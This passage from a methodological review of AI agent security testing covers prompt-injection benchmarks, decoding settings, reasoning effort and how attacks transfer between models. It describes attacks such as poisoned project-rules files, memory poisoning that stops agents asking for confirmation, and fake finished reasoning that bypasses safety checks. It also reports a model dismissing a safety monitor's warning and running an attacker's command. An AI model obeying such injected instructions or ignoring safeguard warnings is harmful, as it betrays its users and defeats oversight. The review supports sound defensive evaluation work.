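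The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. At 0.251, a model that scored 10 points above average would be expected to score about 2.5 points above average under new conditions. At the ends of the interval, that advantage would be zero or nearly 9 points. The interval is too wide to show whether the combined score is almost useless or very reliable. Gringras concludes that nobody should use this score alone to decide whether to deploy a model.

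### Testing the backbone model without the agent

Testing every model in every harness quickly becomes expensive. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) instead tests the model alone at the moment of attack. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step the harness sends the model everything it needs, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the available tools. A researcher can therefore save the input for one step, insert an attack and send the same text to any model.

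Bazinska and colleagues call this saved step a threat snapshot. In one of their examples, a coding assistant has just read a file of project rules and is about to write code. The file includes an attacker's instruction to add a malicious package. The researcher sends the whole input to the model and checks whether the reply contains the package or a plan to add it. The researcher doesn't need to build a working assistant or run the code.

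The benchmark has ten such applications, each with three levels of defence. The researchers collected attacks by turning the applications into a game. Players submitted 194,331 unique attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded, and the researchers selected 210 of the strongest, 21 for each application. They tested 34 models, running each attack five times at each level, for 3,150 scored responses per model.

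The method's main advantage is that it compares models fairly. Every model receives the same text at the same point, so a difference in the results can't come from one harness having better tools or another running out of steps. Commercial models may still include the provider's own filters. The method also makes it practical to compare many models. Allowing a model to reason before answering generally improved its security, but larger models weren't consistently safer than smaller ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure model at each level of defence, although the rankings varied with the type of task under attack.

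The limits are clearer if we add the harness's part to the earlier formula for the attack success rate:

chance that the attack reaches the model × chance that the model complies × chance that the harness carries out the action.

A threat snapshot measures only how the model responds once an attack reaches it. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that it can't measure how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document, and that real harnesses can improve security by restricting the agent's actions. A snapshot also can't detect a harness that installs a malicious plug-in update automatically, because the model never makes that decision.

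Xie and colleagues describe a flaw of this kind in the older version of Claude Code. A smaller model checked the attacker's command and correctly flagged it as unsafe, but the harness passed the warning only as advice to the main model, which dismissed it and ran the command. A snapshot could show that the main model tends to ignore such warnings, but not that the harness failed to enforce them.

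Bazinska and colleagues argue that a model that is weak in a single step will also be weak over several, so their test gives a lower bound on security. This argument is reasonable for the model, but an agent built on a weak model can still be safe if its harness blocks the harmful action.

### When a backbone result carries over to an agent

The ranking of backbone models stays the same when the harness affects them equally. Suppose model A complies with 20% of attacks and model B with 40%. If a harness blocks three quarters of the harmful actions for both, the attack success rates will be 5% and 10%. A's rate is still half of B's, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5, so an analysis in percentage points would show an interaction between model and harness.

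The ranking can reverse if the harness affects the models differently. One model might obey a safety rule in the harness's instructions while the other ignores it, or one might open more web pages and so encounter more attacks. A backbone result is therefore most useful when the new harness's instructions, tools and labels for outside text are similar to those in the original test.

*HarnessRisk* tested four models in three harnesses, and in four of the six possible pairs, the same model was safer in all three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were almost tied on OpenClaw, but GLM-5.2 was clearly safer on the other two. Only GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 had a large gap that reversed. Their gap on OpenClaw was 23.5 points, but a 22.8-point gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M3 didn't reverse, so the size of the gap on OpenClaw didn't predict the reversal.

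Attack success rates are less consistent across harnesses than the models' ranking. Moving one of these models from OpenClaw to another harness changed its rate by an average of 20 points. A developer can use a backbone test to help choose between models, but not to predict how often attacks on the finished agent will succeed.

Some models seem to resist a particular attack in every harness. In the newer results from Xie and colleagues, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor, Cline, Windsurf or Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the attacker's command every time in Cline, Windsurf and Trae, but only 30% of the time in Cursor. The two Claude models' resistance to this attack probably comes from the models themselves and should carry over to similar coding agents. Gemini's result in Cursor depends much more on the harness, so a user who moved Gemini to Cline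 would lose most of the protection.

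## Default settings and decoding settings

Changing a setting can make an agent more or less secure, even when the model and harness stay the same. Security researchers often deal with this by testing agents "at default settings". That phrase can refer to at least four sets of values, although it sounds like it means the settings most people use. The outputs behind a leaderboard come from only one of the four.

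### Four meanings of "default"

Developers choose the settings for their own leaderboard submissions. A developer who wants a high score may allow the agent more steps or attempts than a customer gets, and may switch off a security feature that lowers the score.

*DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a security feature that lowers benchmark scores. Its method makes code-writing models more secure through extra training and "guided inference", which makes a model less likely to choose words associated with vulnerable code. Switching off guided inference raised the scores of all three models tested on HumanEval, an ordinary programming benchmark, with Seed-Coder-8B rising from 72.1% to 79.6%. But on a separate set of security-sensitive tasks, the share of that model's programs that were both correct and secure fell from 80.7% to 61.5%. A developer competing on HumanEval would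 therefore do best to submit with the feature off, even if customers received it switched on. Anyone who downloaded the submitted programs would then be studying a less secure configuration than the one customers use.

The API, the interface through which other software calls a model, has a second set of defaults, which the provider applies when a request doesn't specify its own values. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 12 reasoning models with their developers' default values, including temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. DeepSeek's R1 ran at a temperature of 1, the official API value, while smaller models from the same family ran at 0.6, the value in their published configuration files. Kimi k1.5 also ran at 1, but no public reference for that value existed at the time. Testing every model "at default" can therefore mean testing them at different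 temperatures.

An API default also has no effect if the harness sends its own value. For example, a harness that always requests a temperature of 0 never uses the provider's default.

Product defaults are the settings an agent has when a person installs it and changes nothing. They include decoding settings, but also the tools the agent can use, the instructions the harness gives the model, the actions that need approval, and any filters on inputs or outputs.

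Organisations often change a product's default settings before their staff use it. One administrator might block the agent's internet access, while another might turn off confirmation prompts because people find them annoying. The deployed product can therefore be safer or more dangerous than it is with its defaults.

Chen and Jiang scanned patches from leaderboard submissions, as did Sajadi and colleagues, so their results apply to the agents as configured for those submissions. They also apply to what customers get only if the developers shipped the same settings. A researcher who installs each agent and runs it unchanged tests the product defaults, but has to pay for new runs. Neither approach shows what organisations run, which researchers can learn only from the organisations or their vendors.

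### Permissions, system prompts and safeguards

Some settings determine whether an agent needs a person's approval before it acts. If an agent tries to carry out 40% of injected instructions and its users approve one in ten of those actions when asked, the attack success rate is 4% with confirmation prompts and 40% with automatic approval, even though the model and the attacks are the same. An unattended benchmark run has no user to approve actions, so the harness must either approve them automatically or forbid them. The results are therefore a poor guide to the security of a product that asks users for approval.

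Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested an attack that tries to stop agents from asking for confirmation. The agents saved users' preferences and reused them in later tasks. The attacker told the agent always to use a certain tool, to save this as a permanent preference and not to ask for confirmation. The researchers then cleared the conversation, gave the agent an ordinary task such as drafting an email, and checked which tool it picked. The attacker's tool did the same job as a safe one, but its description marked it as risky. The agents never chose it without the malicious preference, but with that preference in memory they chose it for 97.2% to 100% of tasks, across three models and two toolkits for building agents.

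Those rates depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness gives its model. The prompt in this experiment told the agent to prefer safe tools, but also to follow the user's stored preference. When the preference came back from memory, another line allowed the agent to put it above the default guidelines. The paper's appendix labels that line the "Default Setting", but the researchers wrote it for their experiment.

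An agent that picks the risky tool under this prompt is following its developer's instructions as well as the attacker's. The experiment is good evidence that a poisoned memory can control an agent that is told to trust its memory. It is much weaker evidence about a product that asks the user to approve each new memory, or one whose system prompt forbids risky tools regardless of what the user has said before.

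A tester can also write a system prompt that encourages harmful answers. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) told their models to act as a financial crimes investigator and former "black-hat trader" who explains methods "without moral judgment". Under that prompt, between 53% and 92% of 989 requests for help with financial misconduct succeeded on the first try, depending on the model. These rates may be realistic for an attacker who can write the system prompt, but they are probably too high for someone typing into a bank's customer-service assistant, where the bank writes the prompt.

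Safeguards outside the model raise the same problem. Jiang and colleagues warn that two of the models they tested, Gemini and Kimi, came through APIs with external safety filters, so the results may overstate how safe the models themselves are. Someone choosing between two commercial products will want results with the filters on, while someone planning to download a model and run it without a filter needs results with them off. A comparison that mixes filtered and unfiltered results can make a well-filtered model look better trained than it is.

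### How a model picks the next token

Decoding settings control how a language model turns its predictions into text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities after the decoding settings have adjusted them.

Temperature adjusts how strongly the likeliest tokens dominate. If a token has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

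p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens).

Suppose an agent has read the Django bug report, which contains a planted instruction to send away the project's settings file. The agent is about to name its next tool, and for simplicity only three tokens are possible.

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit | 96.2% | 80% | 59.4% |
| search | 3.4% | 15% | 25.7% |
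| upload | 0.4% | 5% | 14.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of an upload from 5% to 0.4%, and raising it from 1 to 2 increases the chance to 14.9%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes the same as greedy decoding, so researchers often call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, the agent in this example can never choose "upload". Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At a temperature of 1, "edit" and "search" have a combined probability of 95%, so a top-p of 0.9 also removes "upload". At a temperature of 2, their combined probability is only 85.1%, so "upload" stays in if the software applies temperature before top-p. Readers therefore need the temperature as well as the top-p value to tell whether the agent could choose "upload".

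A low temperature isn't always safer. If the planted line is so persuasive that an agent at a temperature of 1 has a 60% chance of choosing "upload", 30% of choosing "edit" and 10% of choosing "search", the agent will upload the file every time under greedy decoding. A temperature of 2 would reduce the chance of an upload to about 47%.

Greedy decoding sometimes gives different outputs for the same prompt, although it shouldn't. Chouldechova and colleagues ran models with k = 1, which is equivalent to greedy decoding, and occasionally got two slightly different answers to one prompt. The cause may have been a low-precision number format combined with the way the software split each model across several graphics cards. Even a test at temperature 0 may therefore need more than one run.

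### One attempt or the best of many

In 2023, Huang and colleagues (not the DeepGuard team) published an attack called generation exploitation, which changes only the decoding settings and leaves the harmful request as it is. The attacker collects eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a program picks the most harmful-looking of the 392. The attack succeeds if a separate judge agrees that this response is harmful. Huang and colleagues also claimed that certain decoding settings made models more vulnerable.

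The attack combined different settings with many attempts, so Chouldechova and colleagues separated the effects of the two. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests under each original setting and at temperatures of 1.5 and 2, for a total of about 250,000 responses per model. For each setting, they could then calculate how often a single response was harmful and how often at least one of the 49 was.

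For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the attack needed both decoding settings that produced varied responses and a rule that counted the best of many.

Llama 2 7B Chat was an exception. Its one-shot rate rose more noticeably with temperature, so the re-analysis only partly contradicts the original claim. Decoding settings can affect the result of a single attempt, but the size of the effect differed even between two models from the same family.

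A one-shot success rate can stay the same while an any-of-k rate rises, because the two depend differently on how success is spread across goals.

| Chance of success for each goal | One-shot | Any-of-5 | Any-of-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 goals always succeed, 90 never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 goals succeed half the time, 80 never do | 10% | 19.4% | 20.0% |
| All 100 goals succeed one time in ten | 10% | 41.0% | 99.5% |

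In the first row, more attempts don't raise the success rate, because the same ten goals succeed each time. In the last row, every goal has a 10% chance of success per attempt, so almost all of them succeed at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995). For a fixed one-shot rate and independent attempts, the any-of-k rate is highest when all the goals are equally likely to succeed.

Raising the temperature moved the Llama models towards the last row. The chance of a harmful response fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. The average hardly changed, but more requests would eventually succeed.

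Repeating a request unchanged can therefore be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a temperature of 2 and with no special wording. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one response as harmful. Chu and colleagues had earlier tested 17 specialised jailbreak methods on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The best method reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a new jailbreak that needs 50 tries should be considered effective only if it beats 50 plain repetitions.

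Real models fall between the rows of the table. Jiang and colleagues collected five responses to each of 60 requests that violate typical usage policies, using each developer's default sampling values. The last column below shows the any-of-5 rate each model would have if every request carried the same risk.

| Model | One response unsafe | At least one of five unsafe | If all requests were equally risky |
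|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 3.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3% | 21.7% | 27.8% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 27.3% | 58.3% | 79.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.0% | 73.3% | 93.4% |
| Sky-T1 | 47.0% | 66.7% | 95.8% |

Five attempts roughly doubled the rate for QwQ and Kimi k1.5 and more than tripled it for DeepSeek-R1, so no single multiplier converts a one-shot rate into an any-of-5 rate. The models' ranking can also change. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B looks safer than Sky-T1 after one response but less safe after five, although the second difference is only four of the 60 requests.

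### Studies in which temperature mattered

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature makes reasoning models less safe. They varied the decoding settings of two small models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests for which all five responses were safe fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k made no significant difference.

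The drop from 30% to under 20% means that the any-of-5 attack success rate rose from 70% to more than 80%. At a very low temperature, the five responses are almost identical, so the any-of-5 rate starts close to the one-shot rate. It can rise as the responses become more varied, even if each one is no more likely to be harmful. Jiang and colleagues also plotted the one-shot rate and describe safety as getting worse overall, so variety may not explain the whole effect. But the drop doesn't measure the change in risk for someone who asks once.

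Their main results also include greedy decoding. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave safe responses 42.8% of the time on 310 requests with greedy decoding, and 58.0% of the time on a subset of 60 with default sampling. The different sets of requests could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that random sampling made the model safer.

The financial study used the same 989 requests at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Dimino and colleagues report that a higher temperature led to more successful attacks and more serious disclosures, but their figures support a much weaker claim. Across nine models, the change in attack success rate between temperatures of 0 and 1 ranged from −2.5 to +3.4 percentage points, with an average rise of about 1.1 points. Their severity score, which has a range of 1.1, changed by at most 0.015.

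The rate rose for eight of the nine models. If temperature had no effect and the models were independent, at least eight would move in the same direction only about 4% of the time. Five of the models belong to the Qwen family, so they are probably not independent. A small effect is plausible, but it would rarely matter when choosing a model, since the models' rates at temperature 0 ranged from 53.3% to 91.7%.

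Letting the attacker continue the conversation had a far larger effect. When a request failed, another language model rewrote it using feedback from the judges, for up to five rounds in all.

| Model | Temperature 0, one round | Temperature 1, one round | Temperature 0, up to five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 53.3% | 53.9% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4% | 61.1% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 79.1% | 82.5% | 98.9% |
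| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 84.2% | 98.9% |

The extra rounds reversed the order of the two safest models. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B had the lowest rate after one round, but after five its rate was well above Qwen3-30B-A3B's. Part of this increase comes from the attacker's ability to adapt rather than from repetition. Even so, a paper that reports the temperature but not the number of rounds omits the more important setting.

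Huang and colleagues, who developed DeepGuard, found that temperature had a clearer effect on generated code. They ran the hardened version of Seed-Coder-8B at three temperatures on 18 short programming scenarios, normally generating 100 programs for each.

| Temperature | Correct | Secure, among correct programs | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.6% | 93.2% | 80.7% |
| 0.4 | 82.2% | 90.8% | 74.7% |
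| 0.8 | 77.7% | 88.8% | 68.9% |

The share of programs that were both correct and secure fell by 11.8 points when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.8. If security among correct programs had stayed at 93.2%, the share would have been 72.4%, so about 8.3 of those points come from the fall in correctness. The remaining 3.4 points come from working programs that contained vulnerabilities. These grew from 5.9% to 8.7% of everything the model wrote, a relative increase of almost half. That increase could matter to a company that generates a lot of code, but the evidence comes from one specially trained model and a small number of scenarios.

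### From chat models to agents

In all three studies, a model answered requests or completed short programs. None tested an agent that uses tools over many steps, and there are reasons to expect temperature to affect such agents differently.

An agent makes many choices in one run, so a small chance of a bad choice each time can add up. In the three-token example, suppose the agent faces the same choice 20 times and a single upload is enough for the attacker. The chance of at least one upload is about 7% at a temperature of 0.5, 64% at a temperature of 1 and 96% at a temperature of 2. These figures rest on two doubtful assumptions, that the choices are independent and that the agent doesn't become more suspicious along the way. But even if the risk adds up much more slowly, temperature could matter more for an agent than for a chatbot that answers once.

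A high temperature can also hinder an attack. Seed-Coder-8B wrote fewer correct programs as its temperature rose, and an agent that makes more mistakes may also fail at an attack with several steps. Qwen3-8B was the only model in Dimino and colleagues' study that became harder to attack at a higher temperature, and they similarly suggest that randomness may have made its answers too incoherent to count as usable instructions.

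There is little direct evidence on agents. Xu and colleagues repeated their memory attack at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, using 36 tools in LangChain, one of their two toolkits. The attack succeeded every time against GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three temperatures. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded 97.2% of the time at temperature 0 and every time at 0.5 and 1.

This is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on greedy decoding. It can't show that temperature is unimportant for agents in general, because a rate of 100% can't go any higher. Thirty-six successes in 36 trials are also compatible with a true rate as low as 92%. Another attack in the same paper, which makes the agent use its tools in the wrong order, succeeded between 52.8% and 69.4% of the time at temperature 0. Testing that attack at other temperatures would have been much more informative.

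A tester would also see identical rates if the temperature setting had no effect. Some providers don't let users set a temperature for their reasoning models, and a harness may drop the value without warning. Testers can easily rule this out by checking that repeated outputs vary more at a higher temperature.

Which settings to test also depends on who controls them. In a jailbreak, the attacker is often the user, who can choose the temperature if the API allows it. A model's one-shot rate at its default temperature then understates the risk, because the attacker can pick a setting that works better for the attack and keep trying. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually an outsider who writes an email or a bug report and can't change the victim's temperature, so the victim's own settings are the right ones to test. The outsider can still send 50 emails, so the number of attempts matters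 for both kinds of attack.

### Reasoning effort

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act. The reasoning effort setting controls how many tokens they use for this, and commercial models usually offer a few named levels. For models that don't accept a temperature, it may be the main setting that users can still change. It has a different effect from temperature, which changes how the model picks each token.

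More reasoning could help a model notice an attack, but it also gives the attacker more text to influence. Jiang and colleagues tested three changes to the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models: skipping it, replacing it with a single sentence telling the model not to think much, and extending it past the point where the model would have stopped. All three made the models safer than they were by default, and skipping the reasoning helped most.

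If both less and more reasoning are safer than the default, a researcher can't estimate the effect of one setting by drawing a line through two others. But part of the benefit of skipping reasoning may depend on what the evaluator reads. On one set of requests, 22.4% of responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. An evaluator that scores the reasoning as well as the answer will record an improvement when the reasoning is skipped, even if the answers stay the same. For an agent, unsafe reasoning that leads to no unsafe action may do little harm unless somebody else can read it.

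In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found that skipping the reasoning had the opposite result. They attacked models that reason about safety rules before answering, mainly OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models. Their simplest attack adds to the user's request a fake, finished piece of reasoning saying that the request is allowed. The model then tends to go straight to its answer, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests.

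The fake reasoning also contains a false claim that the request is acceptable, whereas Jiang and colleagues left the reasoning empty, so the two experiments are not exact opposites. The models' training probably matters too. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to check its safety rules while reasoning, so an attacker who removes that stage removes much of the protection. The smaller R1 models had no comparable check. A "low effort" setting could therefore be harmless for one model and dangerous for another.

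The evidence from agents is also mixed. Reasoning generally made models more secure in the single-step tests by Bazinska and colleagues. In the first Gray Swan competition, Zou and colleagues found only a limited correlation between robustness and the computing power a model used while answering. Most models in the second competition ran with reasoning switched off, so its results may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

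### When a default-settings result holds

A test at a product's default settings supports conclusions about users who keep those settings. How well the result applies to all users depends on how many keep the defaults and what the others change. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time at the defaults and 20% of the time with automatic approval switched on. If 30% of the product's use has automatic approval on, the overall rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%, nearly twice the default rate. These numbers are invented. Vendors could measure the real ones, but outside researchers usually can't.

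The result also applies only to the version tested. A developer can change a system prompt, a permission rule or an API default without renaming the product. Cursor became much harder to attack after a redesign. The phrase "default settings" doesn't identify what a researcher tested unless it comes with a version and a date.

Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. With a one-shot success rate of 10% at default settings, an attacker with 50 attempts could succeed at 10% of goals or at almost all of them. Results for each goal over repeated attempts would show which. A user who faces one careless attacker can rely on the one-shot rate, but a company whose agent reads thousands of outside messages a day needs the any-of-k rate, the share of goals where at least one of k attempts succeeds.

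## Whether attacks found on one agent work on others

The most direct way to check whether agents share a weakness is to replay an attack developed on agent A, unchanged, on agent B, with the same task and attacker goal. If it also works on B, the attack has transferred. This test requires no assumptions about B's rank or training. Both Gray Swan competitions ended with a large replay of this kind.

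### Reading a transfer table

Researchers usually present the results in a table. Each row is a source agent, on which attackers found the attacks, and each column is a target agent, on which researchers replayed them. The figures here are invented.

| Attacks found on | Replayed on A | Replayed on B | Replayed on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (20 attacks) | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| B (100 attacks) | 10% | 55% | 60% |
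| C (200 attacks) | 2% | 15% | 65% |

Attacks that beat A also work on B half the time and on C 70% of the time (row A). Most attacks that beat other agents fail on A (column A), while most attacks work on C regardless of their source (column C).

The diagonal shows how often attacks succeed again on the agent they first succeeded on. These rates are below 100% because a model's output varies between runs. Attacks found on A succeed again on A only 60% of the time, so their 50% success rate on B is close to the highest we could expect.

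A target's overall attack success rate depends on which attacks the researcher includes. Attacks found on B and C succeed on A 14 times in 300, or 4.7%. Adding the 20 attacks found on A, 12 of which work again, raises the rate to 8.1%.

### The first competition

The organisers of the first competition used a stricter automated judge to remove doubtful successes, then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. The table in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* covers 14 models, four of which appear here.

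| Attacks found on | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33% | 23% | 31% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19% | 42% | 36% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 20% | 58% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 8% | 12% | 50% |

Across all 182 pairs of different models, attacks that beat one model worked on the other about 30% of the time on average. Attacks that beat o3 worked on other models 38% of the time on average, compared with 15% for attacks that beat Llama 3.3 70B. About half the attacks from each source model worked on Llama.

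In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on this competition, Andy Zou (2025) put the transfer rate at 15 to 50%, "depending on the model". This is close to the range of averages by target model, from 15% for o3 to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B. But the averages by source model range from 15% to 38%, and the rates for individual source-target pairs range from 5% to 59%. About a quarter of the pairs fall outside Zou's range.

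Zou added that a prompt injection that works in the wild "probably affects your agent deployment as well". This overstates the danger of a single attack, which, at an average success rate of 30%, is more likely to fail on another model than to succeed. The warning is reasonable for someone facing many attacks. If ten different attacks each had an independent 30% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded.

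The replay also included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that ten attacks per scenario were enough to succeed against most models in nearly every scenario, and it describes the attacks as effective on these two models as well. This is strong evidence that the weakness extends beyond the models the participants attacked.

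### The second competition

For the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on the 13 competing models and two others, but skipped computer-use attacks on models that can't process images. The attacks succeeded most often against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). They succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against its successor Gemini 3 Pro, which had not competed, and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5.

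These rates include attacks that were found on the same model they were tested on. Of the attacks, 44 were found on Opus, and at least half of those worked on it again, so attacks found on other models succeeded on Opus no more than about 1.7% of the time.

The results by source varied even more.

| Attacks found on | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% on every other model |
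| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, contributed to the analysis methods and was to receive competition data for its own security measurements. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". It describes the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation, and it gives no transfer rates. "Rarely the other way around" would be more accurate, because attacks that worked on the slightly less robust Sonnet also worked on Opus more than 10% of the time.

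Dziemian (2026) concludes in a company blog post, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything". This slightly overstates how well any single attack transfers, since only 44% of the Opus attacks worked on the most resistant of the other models. That rate comes from just 44 attacks, so its margin of error is about 15 points either way.

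### Why attacks on robust models seem to travel further

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 630 prompt injections on six models, all working on copies of popular websites. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Of the injections that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. This asymmetry is partly arithmetic, because more injections worked on DeepSeek-R1, so the ones that worked on both models are a smaller share of its total.

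Both percentages count the same 71 injections, which worked on both models. In total, 80 injections worked on GPT-5 and 273 on DeepSeek-R1, so the 71 make up 89% of GPT-5's total and 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. When every attack runs on every model, the transfer rate from the model with fewer failures to the one with more is always higher than the rate in the other direction. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't show that attacks on robust models exploit a deeper flaw.

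The size of the overlap is better evidence. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, about 35 of the 80 injections that beat GPT-5 would also have beaten DeepSeek-R1. In fact 71 did, about twice as many, so the two models do share weaknesses. But 77 of the 80 used buttons, which were more effective than links on every model. If half of the 630 injections used buttons, this alone would raise the expected overlap from 35 to about 47. Differences between the websites and tasks may explain some of the rest.

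If attacks that succeed against one agent also work on many others, that doesn't prove the first agent is good at resisting attacks. Attacks that succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick worked widely on other agents, including 57% of them on GPT-5 and 78% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only 17% of attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded, but this may partly be because it lacked the ability to carry them out, since it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks.

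Comparing attacks from different sources on the same target avoids the arithmetic problem. In the first competition, attacks that had worked on o3 also worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23% of the time, compared with 8% for attacks that had worked on Llama 3.3 70B. On Llama itself, the source made little difference, with success rates between 48% and 58%. So attacks that have worked on a robust model seem to be stronger, but the advantage mostly disappears on a target that is weak against attacks from every source.

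Easy scenarios probably don't explain this result, because the attacks from each source model must have covered nearly the same scenarios. The organisers found 4,700 of a possible 4,840 attacks (up to five for each combination of 22 models and 44 scenarios).

In the second competition, however, the 44 attacks on Opus came from at most 17 of the 41 scenarios, and every model may be easy to attack in those scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues also note that participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. A fairer comparison would match attacks found on Opus with attacks found on other models in the same scenarios.

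### Why a transfer rate isn't an attack success rate

A replay uses only attacks that have already succeeded on some agent. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 attacks on agent A, 20 succeed, and 10 of those also work on agent B. The transfer rate is 50%. But the researcher hasn't tried the 980 attacks that failed on A against B, so the full set's success rate on B could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

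Korgul and colleagues ran every injection on every model, so their data show how large this selection effect can be.

| Target | All 630 injections | The 80 that beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 78.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 88.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 73.8% |

A researcher who saw only the last column would greatly overestimate how often these models fail. They would also miss that, overall, more than twice as many injections succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 as against Claude.

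The same effect appears in the second competition. The attack success rate rose from 8.5% during the contest to 45% in the replay for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Opus. The replay rates depend on which successful attacks the researchers selected. Most came from successes against vulnerable models, including 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A replay set with more attacks that had succeeded against Opus would have produced higher rates on almost every model.

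### Model families and harnesses

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses. But transfer between two related models can also be high because the attacks found on the first are strong or the second is weak. Attacks found on GPT-4o succeeded against other models 36% of the time on average, and attacks found on other models succeeded against GPT-4.5 28% of the time. The overall average was 30%, so these two effects together predict a success rate of 36 + 28 − 30 = 34% for GPT-4o's attacks on GPT-4.5. The actual rate was 38%, 4 percentage points higher.

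By the same method, transfer within model families was modestly higher than predicted, by about 6 percentage points from GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o and about 2 points in each direction between the two Sonnets. Transfer between two versions of o3-mini with different reasoning settings exceeded the prediction by much more, about 17 points, with rates of 58% and 59%. Adding the second version to a sample that already includes the first therefore gains little.

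Model family matters more for attacks optimised by computer against one particular model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings of text optimised on Qwen3-4B, using 20 pairs of tasks on which they had already worked. The strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but no more than 7.7% of the time on models from other families, with the highest rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants in Gray Swan's contests usually had to persuade a model in readable text, which may be why their attacks transferred more easily between different developers' models.

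Both competitions replayed attacks on different models in the same simulated scenarios, so they don't show whether an attack still works in a different harness. *QueryIPI* (2025) gives some evidence that the harness affects transfer. It tested malicious tool descriptions in five simulated coding agents, then switched the agents' backbone models. The attack still succeeded 26% of the time on average, but in the simulated version of Copilot its success rate fell from 85% to almost zero. The paper attributes the drop to Copilot's harness, which puts all the tool descriptions on one line. Different models interpret this format differently.

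### When an attack doesn't transfer

A failed replay shows only that one attack failed on one attempt. Attacks often fail when replayed, even on the model they originally succeeded against. In the first competition, two thirds of the attacks that had succeeded against o3 failed when the organisers replayed them on the same model.

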